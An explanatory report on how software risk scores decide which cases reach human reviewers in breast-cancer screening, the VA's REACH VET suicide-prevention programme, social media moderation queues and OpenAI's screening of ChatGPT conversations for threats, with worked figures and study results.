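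Lång and colleagues combined routing and assistance to exploit the bias that a visible score creates. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring X-rays and to miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones.

According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results. The software and one radiologist together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, compared with a 29% increase in MASAI. Seeing the AI's results could explain the larger increase in MASAI, but the studies used the software in such different ways that the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

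### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In Germany, two radiologists read each X-ray independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study, PRAIM, that kept both readers and added software in two places. The software tagged about 57% of X-rays as "normal" in the radiologist's list. It also raised an alert on a small number of X-rays that it rated highly suspicious, but only after a radiologist had judged them unsuspicious. The alert marked the area in question, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

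At least one radiologist used the software to read the X-rays of 260,739 women, and the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it and changed their minds 1,077 times (48%), which led to 541 women being called back and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers in the group. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts they rejected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for them in two to three years of follow-up, which should show whether the radiologists were right to reject those alerts.

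According to the paper, the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. The other radiologist might have caught a few of them, but the total is plausible. It comes to 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women. Reading with the software found an estimated 6.7 per 1,000, one more than the 5.7 found with standard reading, so the alert could account for most of the gain. Slightly fewer women were called back with the software, though chance could explain that.

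Radiologists in PRAIM, which was not a randomised trial, chose for each X-ray whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software for the X-rays tagged normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult images. The comparison group therefore received more of the suspicious X-rays. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI software and 6.0 without it. The larger gap appears only after the researchers adjust for the tag and for which radiologists read each X-ray. Several checks supported the adjustment, but the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan, and the team included staff from Vara, which makes the software.

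### Lists with more cancer in them

When software removes easy cases from a list, disease becomes more common among the rest. If a list keeps a share k of the X-rays and a share r of the cancers, its cancer rate is r/k times the original rate. In MASAI's interim results, the X-rays scoring 10 made up 7.2% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found, so cancer was about 12 times as common among them as in the whole group. A radiologist reading the X-rays that scored below 10 found about one cancer per 1,000.

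These rates matter because people tend to miss what they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same X-rays in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

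Sorting could therefore make radiologists more alert on one list and less alert on the other. Suppose radiologists miss 30 of 100 cancers on an unsorted list. Sorting puts 85 of the cancers on the short, high-scoring list, where radiologists miss 12%, and the other 15 on the long list, where they now miss half. The total missed falls from 30 to about 18, even though women with cancer on the long list are now more likely to have it missed. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because cancer is much rarer on MASAI's high-scoring list than in the experiment's second session.

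In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for X-rays tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert, and 99 seconds for those that triggered the alert. These times could mean that radiologists sensibly spent less time on easy images, or that they had stopped looking properly at anything tagged normal.

### When the software is wrong

In the automation-bias experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong ratings. Nothing so dramatic appears in the screening studies.

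The false-positive rate in MASAI was the same in both groups, which suggests that radiologists were not accepting the software's false alarms, since that should have sent more healthy women for tests. Radiologists also often overrode the default of calling back women with the highest scores. In the interim analysis, they called back only 189 of the 490 women it covered, and 136 of those called back had cancer. An earlier generation of detection software did worse. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which the older software raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% but did not find more invasive ones. They also cite research that linked it to more false alarms.

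Errors of omission are harder to see. PRAIM provides a rough test, because the software scored every X-ray, including those that radiologists read without its help. Among women whose X-rays it rated normal, screening found one cancer per 4,300 in the comparison group and one per 7,700 in the AI group. At the comparison group's rate, screening would have found about 36 such cancers in the AI group instead of 20. Radiologists sent about 5% of these X-rays for joint discussion in both groups, which is evidence against the tag having made them less careful. The counts are also small enough that chance may explain much of the difference. Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the software's alert helped them find 204.

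Bias toward the software's advice does damage only when the advice is wrong, which partly explains the gap between laboratory and clinic. The experimenters planted many wrong ratings. In screening, very few X-rays with low scores contain a cancer, so a radiologist who trusted those scores completely would still miss few cancers. The timing of PRAIM's alert may also help, since it came after the radiologist had formed an opinion. Both studies cover the early use of these tools, and Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage radiologists to rely on the software too much.

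### Where a second opinion is worth most

A high score means that cancer is likely, but not necessarily that another radiologist would change the result. Raghu and colleagues gave an early account of how to assign experts according to how much they would improve the result, using the photographs of diabetic eye damage described earlier. Doctors were less likely to err than the software on only about 5% of the photographs. The software could also pick out a group, making up 44% of the photographs, on which it made no errors. If doctors skip that group, the same number of readings gives each remaining photograph an average of about 1.8 opinions instead of one. Much of the benefit came from these extra opinions, because several doctors together make fewer mistakes than one.

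The simplest way to choose photographs for doctors is by the software's uncertainty,

m × (1 − m)

where m is the estimated probability of disease. The result is 0.25 when m is 50%, and about 0.01 when m is either 1% or 99%. Even this crude rule beat both the doctors alone and the software alone. Predicting the doctors' errors as well as the software's did better still.

In breast screening, this rule would rank the groups in the same order as their risk scores. Radiologists found cancer in 28% of the women in MASAI's highest-scoring 1%, 3% of the others who scored 10, 0.5% of those who scored 8 or 9, and 0.02% of the rest. All of these figures are below 50%, so uncertainty rises with risk, and MASAI's simple rule does almost as well by this measure.

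Uncertainty is only a rough guide to how much a second radiologist would help. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous X-ray, and a second reading can do little to find a cancer that isn't visible. A clinic could measure the benefit directly by having a second radiologist read a random sample of X-rays at each score and counting the extra cancers found. It might find, for example, that second readings are worth restoring for scores of 9.

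### Veterans at the highest risk of suicide

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) launched a programme called REACH VET in 2017. Every month, a model estimates the suicide risk of each patient who has used the VA's health service in the previous two years. The original version used 61 facts from medical records, such as recent suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk, which came to about 6,800 a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.

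A coordinator at the facility passes each flagged patient's name to a suitable clinician. The clinician reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient, and considers changes such as more frequent contact or a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a crisis. The score triggers this review but doesn't decide its result. Patients without a flag keep their usual care, and clinicians can still identify them as suicidal in other ways.

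A score can predict little when the outcome is as rare as suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides, and that only about one flag in 2,000 was followed by a suicide. Random flagging would have missed 99.9%, so the model identified 19 times as many of the patients who died as random flagging would have. Even if the programme saved every patient it flagged, total suicides among VA patients would fall by only about 2%.

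Matthew Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine learning for predicting suicide and self-harm. According to Scimex (2025), they concluded that the predictions are too inaccurate for screening or prioritising patients. This is a strong argument against withholding care from people with low scores, but a weaker one against REACH VET, where a false alarm leads to a telephone call and a review of the patient's treatment. Such a programme can be worthwhile even at very low precision if the extra attention helps.

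### Contact with care, attempts and deaths

Clinicians took time to adopt the programme. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that in March 2017 clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients and reached about a third of all those flagged. By December 2018 they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%. In September 2021, according to McCarthy's slides *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, they tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of the patients they tried.

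Patients are often flagged during a crisis, and many would have improved without the flag. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared flagged patients with those ranked just below them, in the top 0.3% but not the top 0.1%. They made the same comparison for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, using scores calculated afterwards. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt changed from the six months before they entered their group to the six months after.

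| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The programme's estimated effect is the extra 2-point fall. The size of the effect is uncertain because adjusting for only age and sex raises the estimate to 5 points, a surprisingly large change. Clinicians who watch patients more closely may also record more of their suicide attempts, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

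Flagged patients completed about 0.3 more outpatient appointments each over six months and missed fewer, but their number of outpatient mental health visits didn't clearly change. They had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among patients with no recent safety plan, the programme raised the share who got one by about 8 percentage points after adjustment.

The patients just below the threshold attended the same facilities as the flagged patients. If clinicians made time for flagged patients by neglecting the others, the comparison would count the harm to those others as a benefit of the programme. This effect is probably small, because the average facility had fewer than 50 flagged patients a month. However, Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) includes complaints from some coordinators about large caseloads and small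 teams.

Neither of the VA's own evaluations found that the programme reduced deaths. McCarthy and colleagues found no significant effect on suicide within six months. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed patients for up to two years. Estimated suicide risk was 25% higher at one year and 8% lower at two, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two-year confidence interval runs from 32% lower to 24% higher, so the programme could have saved a meaningful number of lives or none. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients.

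Fewer suicide attempts do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide are more often male and tend to be older and in worse physical health than those who survive an attempt. The programme may work less well for this group.

### The 2025 revision

Women made up only 7% of the patients flagged in the first evaluation. In 2024 an investigation by The Fuller Project, a news organisation, found that the model gave extra weight to patients who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not to any equivalent group of women, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among female veterans.

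The VA began using a new version, REACH VET 2.0, in June 2025. Nextgov's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) reports that it includes both of those factors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* says that researchers developed it with 650 predictors and records from more than 7 million veterans, and that it identifies more at-risk patients and performs equitably across demographic groups. These results concern prediction, and no published evaluation appears to have tested whether the patients it flags fare better as a result.

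Ronald Kessler, who helped build the original model, told Government Executive that the VA would reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort, if it applied another model only to patients who had recently been in hospital. No version of the score can cover veterans who don't use the VA. About half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had used neither its health care nor its benefits.

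## The order in which social media posts are reviewed

A social media post can reach most of its audience within hours, so the harm it does depends on when a reviewer sees it as well as whether one does. Large platforms therefore keep reordering their queues as posts gain views, whereas the VA draws up its list of high-risk patients once a month. Most of the evidence on how well this reordering works comes from simulations and from the companies, and little of it is as strong as the randomised trials in child protection and breast screening.

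### From posting to review

Facebook users published about 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023, and the company had about 15,000 reviewers, according to figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is about 4 million posts a month for each reviewer, so software has to make most decisions alone.

Platforms typically compare a post's risk score with two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold and leaves up those that score below the lower one, in both cases without human review. Posts in between join a queue for human review, and users can add others by reporting them. Hotlines and tax offices mostly send reviewers the cases with the highest scores, whereas platforms send them posts with inconclusive scores.

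*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's review queues worked at the time. If a user reported a whole page, software could create a separate review task for each post on it, and two reports of the same post could create two tasks. Software sorted the tasks into queues by language, region and suspected violation. Reviewers took the highest-priority task from the queues they had the skills for, and could leave the post up, act against it or pass the task to someone else.

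Staff may never review a post that ranks low in a full queue. Suppose 1,000 posts join the queue every day and staff review the 200 with the highest priority. A post that ranks 600th today won't move up tomorrow, because about 600 of tomorrow's posts will also rank above it. It waits until people stop looking at it, when a review would achieve little.

Even when reviewers can keep up with a queue, decisions may slow sharply as the reviewers approach full capacity. In one of Facebook's simulations, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas raised the share of reviewers' time in use from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to reach a decision from about 3 minutes to 22.

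### Three rules for ordering the queue

*Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025; revised November 2026) describes three ordering rules that platforms use. In each, p is the estimated probability that a post violates the platform's policies.

- The probability rule ranks posts by p. LinkedIn has used it.
- The recent-views rule ranks posts by p × views in the last period. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used it.
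- The predicted-views rule ranks posts by p × predicted remaining views. Makhijani and colleagues considered it for Facebook.

The researchers judge a rule by adding up p × (views before review) for every post in the queue. Platforms judge themselves in a similar way. Meta, YouTube and Snapchat all publish an estimate of the share of views that go to violating posts.

The rules can disagree completely, as three imaginary posts show.

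| Post | p | Views in the past hour | Predicted remaining views | p × recent views | p × predicted views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal insult | 90% | 100 | 200 | 90 | 180 |
| Dubious health advert | 50% | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 250 |
| New video | 20% | 50 | 10,000 | 10 | 2,000 |

The probability rule puts the insult first, although few more people are likely to see it. The recent-views rule puts the advert first, although most of its audience has already seen it. The predicted-views rule puts the video first, which prevents the most views of violating posts if the predictions are right.

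But a prediction of 10,000 views is only an average. Perhaps one such video in ten gets 100,000 views and the others get almost none. Nine in ten of the reviews would then prevent almost no views, and the platform could have waited a little to see which videos were spreading.

### Why waiting can help

Gocmen and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. In every period, one text post and one video join the queue, and reviewers have time for one review. The table shows the expected number of violating views if nobody reviews the post, and the numbers could be in thousands.

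| Post | First period | Each of the next four periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Video that fades | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Video that spreads | 3 | 6 | 27 |

Half of the videos fade and half spread, but nobody can tell which is which until the second period. A new video has more expected violating views than a text post, both in the current period (3 versus 2) and in total (15 versus 10). Reviewers following either the recent-views or the predicted-views rule therefore always choose the new video and never review a text post. Each text post eventually adds 10 violating views, so violating views average 10 per period.

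Now suppose the platform leaves every new video up for one period, during which it gets 3 violating views. If the previous period's video has started to spread, a reviewer checks it. If it has faded, the reviewer checks the new text post instead. Half of the text posts now get a review, and the other half add 10 views each, or 5 per period on average. The total is 3 + 5 = 8 violating views per period, a fifth fewer than before. Waiting allows some harm, but it frees reviewers to check text posts instead of videos that are about to fade.

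The paper turns this idea into an index called Opportunity-adjusted Remaining Cost. It measures the harm that a review would prevent now, but counts future harm only up to a limit. In slightly rearranged form, it is

index(i) = c(i) + Σ P(i, k) × min(γ, index(k))

where i is the post's current state, such as its age and views so far, and c(i) is the number of violating views expected in this period. P(i, k) is the chance that the post moves to state k in the next period, and the sum covers every possible next state. The limit, γ, is the price of a review, meaning the harm that one more review could prevent elsewhere. Future harm can't count for more than γ because the platform could still review the post next period at that price.

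In the example γ is 10, because a spare review could always go to a new text post. The index is then 2 + 8 = 10 for a new text post, 3 + ½ × 10 = 8 for a new video, and 6 + 10 = 16 for a video that has just begun to spread. Reviewing the highest index first gives the order that reduced the total to 8. Gocmen and colleagues prove that when a system has more posts than it can review, the gap in harm between this rule and the best possible one keeps shrinking as a share of total harm as the system grows.

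### Savings in simulation

A real platform can't calculate the index exactly for billions of posts, so the researchers also propose a simpler version:

p × (views in the last period + predicted value of min(γ, remaining views))

Here γ is a number of views. If γ is zero, this rule is the recent-views rule, and if γ is very large, the rule behaves much like the predicted-views rule.

They tested the simpler version with the daily view counts of 14,041 YouTube videos, in simulations where reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the queue. It produced at least 3.6% fewer violating views than the recent-views and predicted-views rules, and could match those rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. The percentage reduction in hours is much larger because, in an overloaded queue, each additional review prevents less harm than the ones before it.

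The view counts were real, but the researchers drew each video's probability of violating the rules at random between 0 and 100%. About half of the videos therefore violated the rules, and a video's chance of doing so was unrelated to its popularity. On a real platform, some posts may spread *because* they break the rules. Platforms have little data to check this, since a violating post stops gathering views once they remove it.

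The savings persisted when the researchers added errors to the probabilities, but were smaller in a simulation of online adverts. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, so the company could presumably test the index on real queues. Even a 1% saving there would free many hours.

### Severe harm that few people see

None of these rules is based on how severe a violation is. Suppose the insult in the earlier table were instead a threat to kill a named person. The predicted-views rule would still put it last because it is predicted to get few views, even though one of the viewers may be the person threatened. Leaving it up would barely change the platform's published share of views that go to violating posts. The probability rule would put the threat first, but it would rank an equally obvious piece of spam just as high.

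Makhijani and colleagues describe a measure that can correct for this. Facebook's "review value" could depend on a post's severity, its predicted views and the time a review takes. A simple version would be

severity × p × predicted remaining views ÷ minutes of review

If the platform gives the threat a severity of 100 and the other two posts a severity of 1, and all three take equally long to review, the threat scores 18,000 and the video scores 2,000. But someone has to decide that a view of a threat is 100 times as bad as a view of a misleading video. Even then, a threat that only its target sees could be reviewed after a scam with a million viewers. A separate queue for threats, with its own reviewers, avoids this problem but makes it somewhat harder to shift reviewers when other queues are full.

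### Many models and one queue

A platform may run one model for nudity, another for hate speech and others for bullying or fraud. To rank posts from all of them together, it has to calibrate the scores, so that 80% of posts scored 0.8 are violations, whichever model produced the score. *Top K Ranking for Multi-Armed Bandit with Noisy Evaluations* (2021) calls this step crucial when a platform combines scores into one measure of how bad a post is. Suppose the nudity model gives a photograph 0.9, but only half of the posts with that score are violations. The hate-speech model gives a comment 0.7, and 70% of the posts with that score are violations. Calibration lowers the photograph's score to 0.5 and leaves the comment's at 0.7, so the comment moves ahead of the photograph.

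Calibration depends on reviewers' decisions, so a mistaken score can prevent the review that would reveal the mistake, as in the imaginary benefits office. Lykouris and Weng point out that the decisions also arrive late when the queue is congested, and that sending reviewers more posts to learn from their decisions makes the congestion worse.

They also argue that platforms shouldn't choose posts for review by average harm alone. For example, in each of two kinds of post, 60% might do harm and 40% might do good, but the model can't tell which are which.

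| Kind of post | Harm or good done by each post | Average harm | Good lost per post if software removes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Serious | 10 | 2 | 4 |

With two fixed thresholds, the platform might send the minor posts to reviewers because their average harm is close to zero, and remove the serious ones automatically. But reviewing a serious post prevents ten times as much loss as reviewing a minor one. Software may struggle, for example, to distinguish valuable news footage of a war from propaganda, and either mistake could matter a great deal.

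Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm that estimates the loss from letting software decide whether to keep a post, over the time that people would be viewing it. The algorithm sends the post to reviewers only if a weighted version of this loss exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post might therefore be reviewed on a quiet morning but not during an election. When it is unclear whether software should keep or remove a kind of post, the algorithm also sends an example to the front of the queue and learns from the reviewer's decision. Only one such post can wait at a time, which limits the time reviewers spend on these examples.

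In the paper's simulations, accounting for congestion worked substantially better than ignoring it. But the model assumes that reviewers always recognise the true harm of a post. If they make more mistakes when rushed, a platform would learn those mistakes too.

### What reviewers do with the model's output

A high place in the queue doesn't show a reviewer what is wrong with a post. *CST* (2026), a paper on moderating web discussions, gives the example of someone who replies "I agree." The reply may endorse a bigoted remark or support the person objecting to it, and only the rest of the thread shows which.

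Violations in videos are often hard to find. A reviewer may have only a few minutes to check a long video against hundreds of detailed policies. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two reviewing aids at Google. One was a graph under the video, with peaks where a model detected a possible violation. The other marked possible violations on the timeline and named the policy each might break, and reviewers could accept or reject each one. Two ordinary reviewers and one more experienced reviewer judged each video, and the researchers treated the experienced reviewer's decision as correct.

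| Change, as a percentage of the earlier figure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, compared with no help | +9.8% | +1.4% |
| Graph and marked segments, compared with the graph alone | +10.0% | +5.6% |

These figures come from ordinary traffic, in which few videos break the rules. Among videos for which the model had output to display, the marked segments raised recall by 14% and reduced disagreement with the experienced reviewers by 32%. The graph cut review time by 14% for violating videos longer than 10 minutes and by 20% for those longer than 30 minutes. Reviewing with the marked segments took slightly longer than with the graph, but reviewers recorded 24% more violations per video. All the changes are relative, and without the starting figures they don't show how many violations reviewers still missed.

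The researchers saw little evidence of automation bias. Reviewers accepted only 35% of the marked segments, close to the 40% minimum precision the team had set for the model. Of the violations they recorded, 56% didn't overlap with any marked segment, so they were still looking outside those segments. However, the acceptance rate could also be 35% if reviewers accepted some wrong suggestions and rejected an equal number of right ones. The improvement in precision makes that less likely, unless the experienced reviewers saw the same suggestions and made the same mistakes.

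Google's study design measures accuracy better than the Wikipedia studies did, because someone else judged the same videos. It can't show what happened to videos that the system never put in the queue.

### Extra review for well-known accounts

Meta's cross-check programme gave some users an advantage that had little to do with their posts' risk scores. Meta usually removed an ordinary user's post as soon as software or a reviewer found that it broke the rules, but if the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up until more reviewers had looked at it. The lists included business partners, government leaders and celebrities.

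Some removals are worth checking twice. Meta told the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its content decisions, that it was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules. Even if 99% of them were correct, a million a day would be mistakes. Wrongly removing a post by a head of government or a large news organisation may also affect far more people than most mistakes do.

The Board's opinion, published in December 2022, found that the programme seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect human rights, which Meta had said was its purpose. Meta had clear criteria for adding business partners and government leaders to the lists, but the route for journalists and civil society groups was less clear. Listed users' posts also reached reviewers who could apply all of Meta's policies, including exceptions that depend on context. Ordinary users were much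 less likely to get such a review.

Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, partly because the programme selected more posts than its reviewers could handle. The posts remained fully visible during that time, when they were likely to be spreading fastest. A rule-breaking video by the footballer Neymar had more than 56 million views before Meta removed it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Posts from popular accounts are the worst ones to review late by the measure that Gocmen and colleagues use, which is p × views before a review.

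Meta did not show the Board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its usual decisions. The extra reviews might have corrected many mistakes or mostly delayed correct removals.

The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide severe violations during the extra review, hire enough reviewers to keep up, and give people whose speech matters for human rights a separate queue, so that they don't compete with business partners for reviewers' time. Meta had already begun in late 2021 to choose some posts for extra review by their content instead of their author. Meta kept the list-based part of the programme and renamed it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

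### Fewer automated removals, then fewer human reviews

In January 2025 Meta announced changes that would allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. It focused its proactive enforcement on illegal and severe content such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. In proactive enforcement, software looks for violations that nobody has reported. By August, Meta had reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%.

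That doesn't necessarily mean its decisions had become more accurate. If 10% of 1,000 removals are wrong, the company makes 100 mistakes. If it then removes only 250 posts and 10% are still wrong, it makes 25, which is a 75% fall. Social Media Today made a similar objection and reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20%.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items users produced in a quarter. If users produced 200 billion items, that could still mean nearly 200 million wrongful removals. The figure also doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes.

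Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for content enforcement. These companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said people would still make the most complex and important decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

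In Meta's early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also caught 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had found. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system with the company's most experienced reviewers and uses the system only once it consistently does better than existing methods. The announcements don't give sample sizes or results for the kinds of content on which the systems did worst.

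By June, language models had taken over about 50% of that year's requests for human review at Meta, and human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90%, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% to staff, which is a much broader claim. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that in Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors on average and found 10% more violations. Informants told the Financial Times that Meta was making the change mainly to help pay for its investments in AI, which the company denies.

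Reports that the EU requires from large platforms also show a fall in staff. The number of Meta's moderators for the EU fell by 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, reports of bullying on Facebook fell by about 30%, but reports of terrorism-related content on Instagram rose by almost 38%. The staffing figures can't show which posts lost a human review or whether the decisions on them got worse.

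The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says that other companies besides Meta are moving towards language models. The Board says this could bring benefits such as fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for reviewers, but warns that the models struggle with sarcasm and coded language. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, and in October it asked for public comments on how platforms should route posts and pass difficult ones to people.

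A post near the top of the queue used to reach a human reviewer. If a language model handles the review instead, even the highest-priority post can get no human review. Users' appeals usually go to people, but they typically come from users whose posts or accounts Meta has acted against, so they will reveal few of the harmful posts that a model wrongly leaves up.

Meta can look for those posts by sampling what people view and checking how much of it breaks the rules, but the result depends on who does the checking. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. It has also begun using AI to help with these measurements.

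## Conversations with AI chatbots

A conversation with a chatbot usually has only one human participant, so no other user can report it as they could a social media post. If the company's software misses a threat, the company will probably hear about it only from a victim, the police or the news. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company's experts review suspected abuse only when a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, has flagged it. A low risk score is therefore more likely to keep a case from human review than it would be on social media.

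Nobody appears to have published a trial or a threshold study of how risk scores change which conversations people read. The evidence comes from company statements, news reports, lawsuits and tests of one image classifier.

### From a flag to a police referral

By February 2026 more than 900 million people a week were using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence:

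1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, blocklists, models that reason about the content, and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.
2. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on.
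3. A small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

Banning a user and telling the police are separate decisions. Most bans for violence go no further than the company and the user.

The reasoning models in the first step are slower than ordinary classifiers but easier to adapt to a new policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that applies a written policy to content, so staff can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* notes that the public version of this tool can need a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of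 good examples can still be more accurate. One obvious arrangement would be for a faster classifier to scan everything and a reasoning model to recheck what it flags. OpenAI lists both kinds of tool, but its April description doesn't explain how they fit together, where the thresholds are or how many people review cases.

Reviewers also see only the kinds of problem the company has decided to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators once searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore didn't see how many disturbing conversations its users were having. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that couldn't keep up with the disturbing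 content among millions of messages.

According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The page also lists the number of government requests for users' data, including 28 emergency requests. It gives no figure for the conversations that software flagged or that people read.

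### A thousand threats in a billion conversations

Suppose 1,000 out of a billion conversations signal a real threat, and a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 990 real threats and about a million harmless conversations. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be right, even though the classifier is very good by the standards of the other scores in this report.

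ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so it would probably reach a billion conversations in about a week or less. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, reviewing a million would take more than 83,000 hours, or a working week for about 2,100 people.

A second stage can reduce the number of false flags. For example, a slower model might reread every flagged conversation, keep 95% of the real threats and reject 99% of the false flags.

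| Stage | Real threats left | Harmless conversations left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 990 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second model | About 940 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |

About 23 people could now do the reading, but about 60 real threats never reach a person, 10 because the classifier missed them and 50 because the second model rejected them.

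Rejecting 99% of the false flags would be difficult if both models make the same mistakes, such as treating a realistic crime story as a real plan. If the second model rejects only 90%, reviewers get 100,000 harmless conversations along with the 940 threats, so fewer than one in 100 of the conversations they receive is a real threat.

Signals from the whole account can help here. A flag multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by

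0.99 ÷ 0.001 = 990

Suppose one user in a million is planning violence, and the classifier flags 99% of that user's conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's. One flag raises the odds that a user is planning violence to about 1 in 1,000. A second, independent flag would raise them to about even. But flags on the same account are rarely independent. For example, a novelist writing a book about a shooting may set off the classifier every evening. The company learns very little from each further flag on that account, and someone has to read the conversations to find out why they keep getting flagged.

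### The Tumbler Ridge account

Authorities say that in February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, before killing herself. They say she also injured around two dozen people (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some news reports credit employees with flagging the account, but O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system detected it before human reviewers examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police.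 OpenAI banned the account that month but did not refer her.

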